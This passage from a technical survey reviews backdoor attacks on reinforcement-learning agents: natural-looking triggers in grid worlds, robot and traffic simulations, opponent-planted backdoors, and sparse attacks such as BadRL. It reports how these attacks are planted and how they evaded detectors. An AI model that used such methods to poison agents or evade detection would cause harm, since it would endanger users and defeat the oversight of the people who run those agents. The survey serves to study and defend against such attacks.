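So the correction for these agents is small. It would be much larger for a weaker backdoor, where an overall rate of 50% would shrink to 33%. Without the clean agents' score, readers could not tell how much of the success came from the poisoning. The 2021 result lacks that score, but Ashcraft and Karra avoided the problem by counting only triggered episodes in which the agent observed the pattern.

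Randomized LavaWorld has since become a shared test case. The *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, gives detector developers clean and poisoned agents trained in that environment.

### When the agent reacts to the wrong pattern

Colorful Memory tests a trigger on an agent that has to remember what it has seen. The agent starts in a small room that contains either a key or a ball. It then walks down a corridor that ends with a key on one side and a ball on the other, and it should go to the object that matches the one in the room. Ashcraft and colleagues used a recurrent network because the agent cannot see the room and the far end of the corridor at once. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary task demands little memory, since the agent needs to remember only one thing to solve it.

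The walls in the original MiniGrid task are grey, but in Colorful Memory each wall square takes one of six colours at random in every episode. The trigger is a particular arrangement of colours on nine squares at the far end, three squares in the starting room, or all twelve. Any of these arrangements can appear by chance, about once in 216 episodes for the three-square trigger and far less often for the others. The attacker wants the agent to go to the wrong object when it sees the trigger.

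This trigger remains in-distribution even for a network with memory. The colours do not change during an episode, so the unmodified environment could have produced the agent's whole history of observations. The coloured squares are out of view by the time the agent approaches one of the two objects, so it has to remember both which object was in the room and whether the colours matched.

The agent always passes the coloured squares, so the scoring problem of Randomized LavaWorld doesn't arise. Clean agents went to the wrong object in only 2% to 5% of triggered episodes.

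But Ashcraft and colleagues noticed that the poisoned agents often chose the wrong object when the trigger was absent, particularly when the random colours resembled it. A likely reason is that ordinary training gives the agent little practice in telling the exact pattern from a close one. A randomly coloured wall matches any given nine-square pattern in only one or two squares on average, so an agent that reacts to a partial match will be right almost every time in training.

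An agent that responds to partial matches will be triggered much more often than the attacker intended. If it reacts whenever at least five of the nine colours match, for example, it will misfire in nearly 1% of ordinary episodes, although the exact pattern appears in only about one in ten million. A buyer who ran a few hundred test episodes could expect to see several unexplained failures. How well the backdoor stays hidden therefore depends on the rarity of the pattern the network has learned, which may be broader than the one the attacker chose.

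Ashcraft and colleagues responded by adding clean training episodes they call "close-to-trigger". The walls in these episodes carry the trigger with a few squares recoloured, and the rewards are the ordinary ones, so the agent learns to behave normally when it sees a near match. They report that misfires became rarer and that the poisoned agents performed better overall, but they give no misfire rates from before and after the change.

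The 100% score on ordinary episodes cannot fill that gap, because it comes from agents chosen for having perfect scores, which excludes any that still misfired in testing. A test with randomly coloured walls would also contain very few close matches to the trigger, so an agent could pass it and still react to a wall that differs from the trigger in a single square.

### Two blocks beside a robot

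Modified Safety Gymnasium is the simulated robot task with randomly moving blocks. The agent is a three-wheeled car that must drive to a green circle and avoid a red one. It can push the blocks aside but loses some speed when it does. Its distance sensor, a simulated lidar, gives separate readings for the green circle, the red circle and the blocks.

The two blocks that form the trigger keep a fixed distance from the car and fixed angles to the direction it is facing. The researchers drew new angles at random for each trigger. Half of the agents trained with only those two blocks in the scene, and half trained with two extra blocks that might distract them. To teach the car to drive to the red circle when the trigger is present, the researchers swapped the roles of the two circles in the reward, including the small rewards that guide the car during the drive.

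Blocks can drift into the trigger positions by chance in ordinary episodes, but poisoned agents still reached the green circle 98% of the time, compared with 99% for clean agents. Chance matches and near matches therefore cannot have caused many failures, even though the researchers describe no near-miss training for this task.

When the trigger was present, the poisoned agents drove to the red circle as competently as they drove to the green one without it. Their average reward was 32 to 33 in triggered episodes, scored under the swapped rules, and 31 in ordinary episodes, scored under the normal rules. Clean agents ended up in the red circle in only 3% or 4% of triggered episodes, so the two blocks did not send the car there by themselves. This meets TrojDRL's condition for ruling out ordinary fragility. Roughly doubling the size of the network made no visible difference.

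The most realistic of the four tasks also had one of the most dependable backdoors, which may be partly because of how the trigger appears in the network's input. The blocks move with the car, so they produce nearly constant numbers in the same places in every lidar reading. Ashcraft and colleagues compare the effect to that of an attacker overwriting those numbers directly. As an input to the network, this in-distribution trigger therefore has much in common with TrojDRL's fixed patch. The lava cross, by contrast, shifts and rotates within the agent's view with every move, so the network has to recognise it in many positions.

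The constant readings also depended on the simulation, in which the researchers controlled the two blocks and held them in position. People or vehicles trying to flank a real robot would drift, and the researchers did not measure how much drift would stop the backdoor from working. Ashcraft and colleagues call their environments toy problems. They expect natural triggers to make it easier to transfer a backdoor from simulation to the real world, but they did not test this. TrojDRL's fixed pattern worked poorly on the real robot in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, which gives some reason for caution. That trigger was a visual pattern rather than a group of moving objects, so nobody yet knows whether a formation of blocks would work better.

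## Triggers made of event sequences or other agents' behaviour

A trigger can be a sequence of events that each look normal. Suppose a cloud computing company uses an agent to assign incoming jobs to its machines. Job sizes vary, so jobs of about 160, 157, 251 and 233 units would each look ordinary. The trigger can be the differences between consecutive jobs: a tiny drop, a jump of more than 90 and a moderate drop. Chen and colleagues argue that checks on single observations often fail against triggers like this, which span several steps and may depend on how two agents interact.

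The agent needs several observations to recognise such a trigger, and someone, such as a customer, an opponent or another driver, has to produce the events in the right order.

### A pattern in the job queue

*A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents the job-scheduling attack. The simulated scheduler assigned jobs to ten virtual machines and earned more reward the sooner each job finished. The trigger was a set of rules about the differences between four to six successive jobs.

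To plant the backdoor, Yu and colleagues changed some jobs in the training data to fit the trigger's rules. For the next three to seven jobs, they replaced each reward r, a number between 0 and 1, with 1 − r, so that bad assignments earned high rewards. The agent learned to schedule badly for a short time after the trigger and then return to normal. They chose a limited effect because a permanent one would be easier to notice. Performance fell after 97.5% of triggers on average, and without the trigger the agent performed 97.8% as well as a clean one.

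The agent used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network whose memory fades, so the researchers kept both the trigger and its effect to ten steps or fewer. The agent struggled most to learn a trigger that contained an "if–then" rule, and a larger network learned it better.

The whole sequence could occur naturally, but almost never would. Job sizes in the simulation averaged 200 units with a standard deviation of 20. One of the triggers required a jump of 90 to 100 units between successive jobs, which would happen about once in 1,900 jobs if sizes are independent. The other rules make the full pattern far rarer. The jump is also more unusual than any of the four jobs in the example above, so a monitor that compared successive jobs would be more likely to detect the trigger than one that checked each job separately.

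At deployment, the attacker could be an ordinary customer who submits jobs of chosen sizes. But the jobs must arrive consecutively, and other customers' jobs could come between them. The researchers wrote the pattern directly into the list of jobs, so they did not test for this problem. They also describe the trigger as invisible and the attack as resistant to defences, but they report no attempt to detect it. Their evidence for stealth is that the agent performs well without the trigger.

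### An opponent that stands still

In a two-player game, the agent observes its opponent, so the opponent's moves can be the trigger. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first backdoor of this kind in competitive reinforcement learning. It targets simulated robots that race each other, block each other's path or wrestle. The opponent triggers the backdoor by standing still for a short time, and the agent then tries to lose as quickly as possible.

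A robot that does nothing may block its opponent's path and so take longer to lose. The researchers therefore trained a separate agent to lose quickly by penalising it for every extra step. It lost in 12% to 51% fewer steps than a robot that did nothing.

They then wrote a program that played to win until the trigger appeared and switched to the losing agent afterwards. A buyer who inspected the program would have found the switch, so the researchers recorded its games and trained a single LSTM to imitate them. The network needs memory because it has to keep losing after the opponent starts moving again.

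The table shows how often the backdoored agent won and lost. The remaining games were ties.

| Game | Wins without trigger | Wins with trigger | Losses without trigger | Losses with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, four-legged robots | 49.9% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 73.8% |
| Race, two-legged robots | 47.1% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
| Blocking game | 49.9% | 17.0% | 50.1% | 83.0% |
| Sumo wrestling | 28.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 34.4% |

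The trigger reduced the agent's wins in all four games, but it did not always help the opponent win. In the race between two-legged robots, the opponent won less often with the trigger than when it played normally, because 69% of the triggered games ended in a tie.

Without the trigger, the agent won about as often as a clean agent, except in sumo, where it won 28% of games and the clean agent won 36%. The clean agents played only against normal opponents, so the study does not show whether the pause would also hurt a clean agent.

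Standing still is legal, and any single image of a motionless robot could come from an ordinary game, though a long pause is less natural in a player trained to win. Wang and colleagues chose the pause as a compromise, because the agent would struggle to recognise a trigger that looks too much like normal play. They call the trigger "indiscernible to the human eye" but report no test with human viewers.

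Their own results suggest the claim depends on the length of the pause. In the race between four-legged robots, the agent won 41% of games after a five-step pause and 5% after a hundred-step pause. In the blocking game, a 30-step pause reduced its wins to zero. But the agent trained to lose lost that game in only about 63 steps, so a viewer might see the opponent stand still for nearly half of it.

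The attack also needed heavy poisoning. In the race between four-legged robots, the triggered agent still won 44% of games when 10% of its training data was poisoned, but only 26% when 40% was poisoned.

Because the trigger consists of legal moves, a defender can search for it by playing against the agent. PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse look for sequences of opponent moves that make the agent perform badly.

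### A car that brakes

In traffic, an attacker can use other drivers' everyday behaviour as a trigger. *Stop-and-Go* (Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, 2020) simulated a 230-metre ring road with 21 vehicles. Human drivers on such a road tend to create waves of braking and acceleration even when nothing blocks the way. A single autonomous car can smooth out these waves, and the researchers planted a backdoor in the agent that controls it.

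The trigger is a specific combination of the autonomous car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. The attacker drives the car in front and brakes until all three reach the trigger values. In the "insurance attack", the autonomous car then accelerates and hits the attacker's car. The attacker can claim compensation, since many countries blame the driver behind for such a collision. In the "congestion attack", the autonomous car brakes sharply and speeds up a few seconds later, which restarts the traffic waves.

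The insurance attack caused a crash in all 20 simulations with different starting conditions. A clean controller braked and avoided the crash when faced with the same manoeuvre, so the backdoor was responsible. Without the trigger, the backdoored controller earned an average total reward of 468.2, compared with 469.2 for the clean one. The researchers used 800 trigger examples alongside 80,000 genuine ones.

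The attacker's braking takes time, but the agent's network has no memory and reacts only to the current speeds and gap. The trigger is therefore a single observation, which the attacker produces by braking but which ordinary traffic can also produce.

Wang and colleagues tested their triggers' stealth more directly than either of the studies above. They measured each trigger's Mahalanobis distance, which is how far an observation lies from the average, given how speeds and gaps usually vary together. The insurance trigger scored 8.8 and the congestion trigger 15.5, both well below 27.0, their limit for 99% of genuine observations. But they had selected the triggers to stay below this limit, so the triggers were guaranteed to pass. Better evidence is that activation clustering and spectral signatures, two detectors that look for differences inside the network, could not distinguish triggered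 inputs from clean ones.

An innocent driver who brakes at the wrong moment could produce the same numbers and cause a crash. The researchers compared the two controllers without the attack from three starting times, after waves had formed, and found similar rewards. This suggests that ordinary braking did not set off the backdoor in those runs, but three starting times on one small road cannot show how often it would.

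In *Don't Watch Me*, Yu and Liu (2022) extended the idea to a sequence of manoeuvres. The attacker drives an ordinary-looking car near an autonomous car whose policy tracks how traffic changes over time. They report an attack success rate above 98.5% and a change in performance of less than 3.1%, and say that the attack withstands existing defences.

### One backdoored agent in a team

In *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yan and Liu (2024) aimed to make a whole team of agents fail by controlling one member. They used a version of the strategy game StarCraft in which eight agents each control one soldier. They retrained one agent and left its seven teammates unchanged.

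The trigger is an enemy soldier moving west, east, west and east again at set distances from the backdoored agent. For the next 20 steps, the agent leaves the battle but stays within its teammates' sight. Some teammates follow it or stop attacking. The team stops concentrating its fire on one enemy at a time and loses.

During the attack, the researchers gave the agent the reverse of the team's ordinary reward, so that it gained when the team did badly, plus a bonus for changing its teammates' behaviour. To calculate the bonus, they ran each time step twice, once with the agent's normal move and once with its new move, and counted the teammates that acted differently. With one common training algorithm, the attack success rate was 79.1% with the reversed reward alone, 13.2% with the bonus alone and 91.6% with an equal mix.

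Success here means the relative fall in the team's win rate. A clean team won 95.6% of games, so a fall of 91.6% leaves a win rate of about 8%. Without the trigger, the backdoored team's win rate was a relative 3.7% lower than the clean team's.

The agent needs its recurrent network to recognise the trigger, because no single position of the enemy soldier reveals the pattern. Each move is legal, but the trigger also requires the enemy to be within a distance band only 0.2 units wide at each step. In the experiment, the researchers took control of the enemy soldier when it was in the right place. A human player might find it difficult to position the soldier precisely enough, unless the agent also responds to near matches.

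Yu and colleagues report no detection test for this attack. They say their earlier work proved that such triggers are stealthy and hard to detect, and they cite two papers. One of these, the job-scheduling study, contains no detection test either.

The follow-up study, *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), does include such tests. It covers three StarCraft maps and three training algorithms, and replaces the reversed reward with a reward for pushing teammates towards situations in which earlier teams had failed. Attack success ranged from 81% to 100%, and the team's win rate without the trigger fell by 1.5 to 7.1 percentage points.

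Activation clustering and spectral signatures again failed to separate triggered from clean inputs. BIRD, a detector designed for reinforcement learning, caught two of the nine backdoored models. Fang and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to the delay between the trigger and the harmful behaviour. The delay may explain BIRD's result, because BIRD checks whether reward falls while a suspected trigger is present. It is a less convincing explanation for the other two detectors, because they also missed the Stop-and-Go triggers, to which the car reacted at once. The study does not compare delayed and immediate versions of the attack.

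Fang and colleagues also attacked a team in Pursuit, the game in which Ashcraft and Karra had retrained one pursuer. Their trigger is an evader moving west, south, east and then north in a small square near the backdoored agent. An evader moving at random would make these four moves in order about once in every few hundred attempts. The trigger also requires the evader to be in the right place relative to the agent, but it can still occur without an attacker.

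### An opponent that plants the backdoor

In all the attacks above, the attacker alters the agent's training data or controls its training. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fox in the Henhouse* that an attacker can plant a backdoor just by playing against the agent. Developers often download ready-made opponents for their agents to train against. In this supply-chain attack, the downloaded opponent makes only legal moves and has no access to the agent's observations, rewards or network.

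The opponent usually plays to win, but occasionally it does nothing for four steps, which is the trigger. If the agent responds with the moves the attacker wants, which in most of the main tests means also doing nothing for four steps, the opponent starts losing on purpose. This raises the agent's score, so the agent learns to copy the pause. If the agent does anything else, the opponent goes back to playing normally. Like the malicious simulator in Daze, the opponent exploits the developer's own reward function, but it raises the agent's reward for complying rather than lowering it for refusing.

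Liu and colleagues tested the attack in three two-player Atari games. The table gives results for one training algorithm. During training, the opponent started the trigger with a probability of 3%. Attack success is the share of triggers that produced the planted behaviour.

| Game | Attack success, no recurrent memory | Attack success, LSTM | LSTM agent's score, no triggers | Score, triggers in 5% of steps | Score, triggers in 30% of steps |
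|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 34.4% | 48.0% | 14.1 | 9.2 | 3.7 |
| Boxing | 35.0% | 91.3% | 82.6 | 75.1 | 13.1 |
| Surround | 67.3% | 83.2% | 9.0 | 7.0 | 0.7 |

Memory helps here but is not essential, because every network received the ten most recent frames, which is enough to show a four-step pause. The researchers suggest that the LSTM did better because it could link its response to the later reward.

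The paper's headline result is that the agent's score fell by more than 80%. In Boxing and Surround, it fell that far only when the opponent spent 30% of its time performing the trigger, which a spectator would probably notice. When the opponent spent 5% of its time on it, the score fell by 9% in Boxing and 22% in Surround.

A four-step pause is a natural sequence, since any player may hesitate, so it could set off the backdoor by accident. Against a normal opponent in Surround, the planted four-step pause made up only 0.7% of the agent's behaviour, so accidents seem to have been rare. But that opponent was another trained agent, and a human player might pause more often.

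The researchers also found that scores, game lengths and a measure of the network's learning progress in Pong followed similar curves in training with and without the attack. They conclude that a developer would struggle to notice the attack, and that the backdoor doesn't interfere with normal play. The second claim conflicts with another of their Pong results, in which a network without recurrent memory saw its score against a normal opponent fall from 18.9 to 15.3 at the 3% setting and to 12.2 at 5%. A developer might still miss this drop without a clean agent for comparison, because the scores in training and testing were similar.

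The downloaded opponent itself may be easier to catch, because it needs extra code that a developer could find by inspecting the download. It has to track its own score and switch between winning and losing, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is slightly more than an ordinary neural network can do. BackdooRL avoided the extra code by training one network to imitate the switch, but its attacker controlled the victim's training.

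## Sparse attacks: choosing which moments to poison and trigger

A natural-looking trigger can still reveal an attack if it appears too often, as the opponent's repeated pauses can in *Fox in the Henhouse*. A sparse attack uses fewer triggers, and only at the moments when they do the most damage.

The same wrong action can be harmless or end the game, depending on when the agent takes it. *BadRL* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Breakout in which the paddle has to move right to meet the ball, but the target action is to stay still. The agent can miss a step and catch up if the ball is far away, but it loses a life if the ball is about to pass the paddle.

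TrojDRL poisoned at regular intervals and then kept its patch on screen, regardless of this difference. Cui and colleagues argue that many of those triggers achieved little and made the attack easier to notice. Their attack, BadRL (AAAI 2024), is designed to pick only the moments that matter.

### Who might notice the trigger

An attack can be sparse in training, in deployment or in both, and a different observer matters in each case.

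During training, the observer is the developer, who may look through some of the agent's observations and rewards. If the developer checks 1,000 random steps, the sample has about a 22% chance of containing a poisoned step at TrojDRL's poisoning rate of 0.025%, and about a 3% chance at BadRL's rate of 0.003%. A program that checks every step would still examine all the poisoned ones, so a low rate mainly protects against spot checks. Cui and colleagues say that their limit on poisoning offers no theoretical guarantee against visual inspection.

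In deployment, a person may watch the agent's input, or a filter may screen it. A person could easily miss a patch that appears in one step out of 200. A filter that examines every step has fewer chances to catch a sparse trigger, but one detection may be enough to reveal the attack. Sparsity also doesn't hide the damage. If the owner replays the moments before a failure, a well-timed trigger will be among them.

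An attack that is sparse in one phase, training or deployment, isn't necessarily sparse in the other. TrojDRL was sparse only in training. The insurance attack in *Stop-and-Go* was closer to the reverse. It put triggers in about 1% of the training examples but needed only one trigger at deployment to cause a crash.

### Attack value

To compare moments, Cui and colleagues give each state an attack value. This is the expected future reward that the agent loses if it takes the target action a⁺ instead of the best action:

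attack value of s = Q\*(s, best action) − Q\*(s, a⁺)

Q\* is the action value for an agent that plays perfectly from the next step on. The attack value is zero if the target action is already the best one, and it is never negative.

Take the grid with lava again, with a discount factor of 0.9 and "right" as the target action. The agent could be on any of three squares, each three moves from the goal:

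| What lies to the right | Q\* of the best action | Q\* of moving right | Attack value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next square on the way to the goal | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| A square one move further from the goal | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Lava | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |

A trigger on the first square would achieve nothing, because the agent would move right anyway. A trigger on the second would delay the agent by two moves. An attacker who could use only one trigger would wait for the third square.

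The formula assumes that the agent makes a single mistake and then plays perfectly, so it can underestimate the effect of repeated triggers. Suppose the attacker pushes the agent back every time it gets within three moves of the goal. Each push has an attack value of only 0.15, but together they keep the agent from ever reaching the goal. TrojDRL's long runs of patched screens work in a similar way.

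### How BadRL picks its moments

An attacker cannot know Q\* exactly. Cui and colleagues assume that the attacker has a simulator of the victim's task and can practise in it for as long as necessary before the attack. The attacker can then estimate Q\* and use it to estimate the attack value of any state.

During the victim's training, the attacker considers only states in which a well-trained agent would take one particular action, such as moving right in the Breakout example. The attacker poisons a state only if its attack value is among the highest few per cent of such states seen so far, and stops after poisoning a fixed share of all training steps. In deployment, the attacker again shows the trigger only in states with a high attack value, which requires evaluating each state as the game runs.

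BadRL does much the same as TrojDRL at a poisoned step, and it also has a strong and a weak version. Its trigger is out-of-distribution because the game never draws that pattern, so any stealth in deployment has to come from the trigger's timing and design.

BadRL's rewards are less conspicuous than TrojDRL's because the attacker uses the smallest positive reward that the game gives instead of always using 1. But the penalty is the negative of that amount, so a simple range check would still catch it in any game that never gives negative rewards.

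Other researchers have used the selection rule outside games. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a study of defences for agents that control mobile phone networks, uses it in one of four test attacks. In this version, the attacker poisons a step whenever the best action's value exceeds the target action's value by more than a cutoff.

### Fitting the trigger to the main task

At a poisoning rate of 0.003%, the agent goes through about 33,000 ordinary steps for every poisoned one. Neural networks tend to lose what they have learned if later training doesn't reinforce it, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A backdoor trained so rarely could fade between poisoned steps.

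In BadRL, Cui and colleagues tune the trigger's position and colours so that triggered and ordinary screens produce similar gradients. A gradient is a list of small changes to the network's weights that would improve its response to a training example. Ordinary training may gradually undo the backdoor if the two gradients are unrelated, but if they are similar, learning the game should also help preserve the response to the trigger.

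They measure the resemblance by mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. This is an imperfect measure of whether two gradients point in the same direction, because it is also high for exactly opposite gradients, whose updates would cancel out. The claim that tuning aligns the backdoor with the main task therefore rests more on the experiments than on the formula.

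One of those experiments compares BadRL with BadRL-CE, a version that tunes the trigger to push the current network towards the target action, as an evasion attack would. Cui and colleagues expected BadRL-CE to do worse because the network keeps changing during training, so a trigger tuned to it at one point may not work later. BadRL-CE's attack success was only 0.43% in Breakout, but it reached 100% in Pong and Q\*bert and 90% in Space Invaders.

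Cui and colleagues don't make clear how many patterns the BadRL attacker uses. They describe the triggers as specific to each observation, but their written algorithm takes a single pattern as input, and the extended version of their paper gives one position for the Breakout trigger.

### BadRL and TrojDRL in four games

Cui and colleagues compared BadRL with TrojDRL in four Atari games, using the same poisoning rate for both. Each result is an average over 150 games, 30 for each of five training runs. Attack success is the share of triggered steps on which the attack works, and score lost is how far the agent's score during the attack falls below that of a normally trained agent.

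| Game | Poisoning rate | Attack success, BadRL | Attack success, TrojDRL | Steps with trigger, BadRL | Steps with trigger, TrojDRL | Score lost, BadRL | Score lost, TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.003% | 100% | 99.4% | 4.69% | 12.47% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Breakout | 0.003% | 100% | 26.8% | 0.47% | 1.04% | 84.9% | 3.1% |
| Q\*bert | 0.002% | 100% | 35.3% | 0.99% | 2.02% | 75.9% | 5.4% |
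| Space Invaders | 0.002% | 100% | 15.9% | 4.90% | 8.62% | 76.1% | 32.6% |

BadRL did more damage with fewer triggers in every game. The paper presents "50% fewer attacks" as a finding, but the test's design made a gap of about that size likely. The researchers let TrojDRL patch consecutive screens until it had used twice as many triggers as BadRL or the game ended.

The poisoning rate also put TrojDRL at a disadvantage, because it was about an eighth or less of the rate in Kiourti and colleagues' own successful experiments. The comparison shows that TrojDRL mostly fails when poisoning is this rare, but not that it fails under its usual conditions.

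The Breakout result is also weak evidence about timing, because the TrojDRL agent ignored almost three-quarters of its triggers and would probably have kept most of its score whenever they appeared. Pong is a better test because both agents nearly always responded to the trigger. BadRL eliminated its agent's entire score with the trigger in fewer than 5% of steps, while TrojDRL reduced its agent's score by 88% with the trigger in more than 12%. This is the clearest sign in the table that choosing when to show the trigger during deployment makes the attack more effective.

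Some of TrojDRL's figures are odd. In Q\*bert, its agent kept only 78% of a normal agent's score without the trigger but, according to the table, about 95% with it. Triggering a backdoor should not improve the score, so the measurements may be noisy or use different baselines. In Space Invaders, the agent responded as the attacker intended to only 16% of the triggers but lost a third of its score, which suggests that the patch also disrupted the agent in other ways.

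The table also has no row for a clean agent tested with BadRL's trigger, so readers cannot tell whether some of the damage would have occurred without poisoning. This comparison matters more for BadRL than for TrojDRL because BadRL's trigger is tuned to the network.

The number of poisoned steps the attack needed is also uncertain. Cui and colleagues report that BadRL reached 100% attack success in Breakout after 30,000 training steps, which would include only about one poisoned step at a rate of 0.003%. More likely, "training steps" here means network updates, each of which uses many observations.

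### Which part of BadRL makes it sparse

BadRL combines careful choice of states with a tuned trigger. To separate some of these effects, Cui and colleagues trained three versions in Breakout at three poisoning rates. The full version tunes the trigger and controls the agent's actions. BadRL-W does not control actions. BadRL-M does, but uses a hand-made trigger, a randomly shaped pattern whose position and colour the researchers chose by a simple search.

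| Version | Attack success at 0.3% | Attack success at 0.03% | Attack success at 0.003% | Clean performance at 0.3% | Clean performance at 0.03% | Clean performance at 0.003% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BadRL | 100% | 100% | 100% | 24% | 97% | 100% |
| BadRL-W, no control over actions | 100% | 82% | 88% | 53% | 96% | 99% |
| BadRL-M, hand-made trigger | 100% | 93% | 4% | 0.2% | 84% | 98% |

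All three versions choose states by attack value, but BadRL-M almost completely fails at the lowest poisoning rate, so choosing the right states is not enough to make such rare poisoning work. In this experiment, the attack also needed the tuned trigger. Control over actions mattered much less, since BadRL-W still reached 88%.

At the highest rate, every version planted a working backdoor but badly damaged the agent's ordinary play. The agent with the hand-made trigger scored 0.2% of normal, so any developer would have rejected it.

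The experiment doesn't test the opposite case, in which the attacker keeps the tuned trigger but picks training steps at random, so it can't show how much the choice of states contributed in training. SleeperNets picks its training steps at random and still succeeded in Breakout at an even lower poisoning rate, which gives some reason to doubt that this choice is essential. However, SleeperNets has other advantages, including rewards that adapt to each episode.

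### The re-test of BadRL-M

Rathbun and colleagues compared SleeperNets with BadRL-M and the weak version of TrojDRL in six tasks. The table gives each attack's success under the better of two reward settings, averaged over three training runs.

| Task | Poisoning budget | BadRL-M | Standard deviation, BadRL-M | Weak TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.03% | 99.3% | 0.6% | 99.8% |
| Q\*bert | 0.03% | 47.2% | 22.2% | 98.4% |
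| Car Racing | 0.5% | 44.1% | 47.0% | 73.0% |
| Highway Merge | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 57.2% |
| Safety Car | 0.5% | 70.6% | 17.4% | 86.7% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 38.8% | 41.8% | 97.5% |

BadRL-M worked in Breakout but failed completely in Highway Merge, where an agent drives a car near a motorway entrance. Weak TrojDRL, which chooses training steps without regard to attack value, did better in all six tasks. So choosing the most damaging states brought no advantage on this measure when the trigger was hand-made.

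These results are weak evidence of how well the full attack works, because BadRL-M lacks the tuned trigger that made BadRL work at very low rates. Rathbun and colleagues give two reasons in their appendix for leaving it out. Tuning requires access to the gradients of the victim's network, which they didn't want their attackers to have. It is also a separate technique that an attacker could add to any backdoor attack, so they considered it fairer to give every method the same fixed pattern.

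It is less clear whether Rathbun and colleagues' BadRL-M could control the agent's actions, as Cui and colleagues' version could. Rathbun and colleagues say they chose versions suited to a less invasive attacker, but they explicitly rule out control over actions only for TrojDRL. The two papers may therefore use the same name for slightly different attacks.

The two groups also measure success differently. Cui and colleagues counted only the steps BadRL selected for showing its trigger. Rathbun and colleagues showed the trigger on every observation, including at many moments that a BadRL attacker would never use and for which BadRL-M had not trained the agent. An attack could fail this test and still work at the few moments its attacker cares about.

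The two studies broadly agree where they overlap. In Breakout at a rate of 0.03%, Cui and colleagues found 93% attack success and 84% clean performance for BadRL-M. Rathbun and colleagues found 99% attack success and 84% clean performance with the larger of their two rewards. With the smaller reward, attack success fell to 41%, so the result depends heavily on the size of the reward the attacker gives for the target action.

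That dependence suggests why Highway Merge was so hard. On the grid, suppose the attacker pays the agent a bonus c for stepping right when it sees the trigger and charges it c for any other move. If the square to the right is lava, the agent earns c and the episode ends. If it avoids the lava, it pays c but can still expect 0.81 from the goal. If no more triggers follow, it will choose the lava only if

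c > 0.81 − c, or 2c > 0.81

On the square where "right" means a step back, the same calculation gives 2c > 0.15. In both cases, twice the bonus has to exceed the attack value. The rule that picks the most damaging states therefore also picks the ones where the agent would lose the most by obeying.

Rathbun and colleagues offer a compatible explanation for Highway Merge, where the target action was to merge right. They believe this task was the hardest for both older attacks because merging right at the wrong time can easily cause a collision. Even with a larger budget that let BadRL-M poison 5% of training steps, its success rate stayed below 40%.

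### Does the attacker know the victim's task?

Rathbun and colleagues also object to BadRL's assumption that the attacker has a simulator. To estimate attack values, the attacker needs full access to an unpoisoned version of the victim's task. They consider such access unlikely when a company trains its agent on a proprietary task.

Cui and colleagues defend this assumption by saying that earlier work often makes it too. Their example is an attacker who targets a self-driving car and collects data by driving their own vehicles in similar areas. This is plausible for public roads, but collecting data would be harder if the agent managed a company's private warehouse or traded on data that outsiders cannot see.

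The objection is strongest against an attacker who only tampers with data from outside. Someone who builds the training environment, or trains the agent for a client, already has access to the task. The attack also doesn't need exact attack values, because the rule only ranks states. But the published tests used Atari games, which anyone can copy perfectly, so they don't show how the attack would perform with a rough simulator.

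Cui and colleagues call BadRL a "black-box attack" because the attacker doesn't know which learning algorithm the victim uses. But tuning the trigger requires gradients from the policy network, as Rathbun and colleagues point out, so the attacker in the full version knows much more about the victim than a black-box attacker would.

### Choosing when to start: TooBadRL

*TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also tries to get more from each trigger, but its attack chooses when in training to begin poisoning rather than which individual states to poison. It begins once the agent's performance on its ordinary task stops improving. When the researchers instead poisoned a simulated hopping robot from the start, the robot learned the backdoor quickly but hardly learned to hop.

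The trigger changes only one of the numbers that the agent observes. Li and colleagues pick the number with the most influence on the agent's actions, then search its permitted range for the value that best produces the target action. That value is valid on its own, but the environment might never produce it alongside the other observed numbers. The search uses the gradients of the partly trained policy, so the attacker again needs access to the victim's network.

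The researchers compared TooBadRL with five other attacks in nine control tasks, including balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. With PPO, a common training algorithm, TooBadRL's attack success ranged from 87% to 100%, compared with 68% to 97% for BadRL. BadRL's agents performed the ordinary task better in six of the nine cases, but TooBadRL had the best average score in all nine on a measure that combines attack success with performance on the ordinary task.

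The paper's introduction overstates some of these results. For example, it gives an attack success rate of 99.94% for the Acrobot task, but that figure is a combined score from a smaller experiment. In the main comparison, the attack success rate in Acrobot with PPO was 94.8%.

Li and colleagues also tested Ashcraft and Karra's in-distribution attack. With PPO, it succeeded 96% of the time in the pole-balancing task but almost never with a simulated two-legged walker. This is a rare direct comparison between natural triggers and attacks that optimise the trigger. It is hard to interpret because Ashcraft and Karra built their triggers around features of particular environments, such as lava and nearly trapped evaders, which have no obvious equivalent in the control tasks.

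### Choosing steps after the episode: SpecDRL

An attacker who edits episodes after they end can see which moments mattered, without practising in a simulator first. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (ICML 2026) introduced SpecDRL, which uses this hindsight to rank time steps by the reward that followed them and by their temporal-difference error, which measures how far the outcome of a step differed from what the agent expected. Steps with large errors strongly influence learning.

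SpecDRL is also designed to hide the changes it makes at those steps. It places the trigger in the parts of the observation that are least sensitive to change and adjusts the rewards so that the agent's estimates of future reward remain nearly consistent. The reward adjustment is meant to avoid the conspicuous rewards of TrojDRL and SleeperNets.

In 12 Atari games, SpecDRL achieved nearly 100% attack success, planted the backdoor faster and preserved ordinary performance. However, Atari is a fairly easy test. Rathbun and colleagues found Breakout and Q\*bert so susceptible to backdoors that they turned to other tasks. BadRL-M's results in Breakout and Highway Merge show that success in one Atari game can be weak evidence of success in a driving task.

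### Choosing steps for a real robot: DGBA

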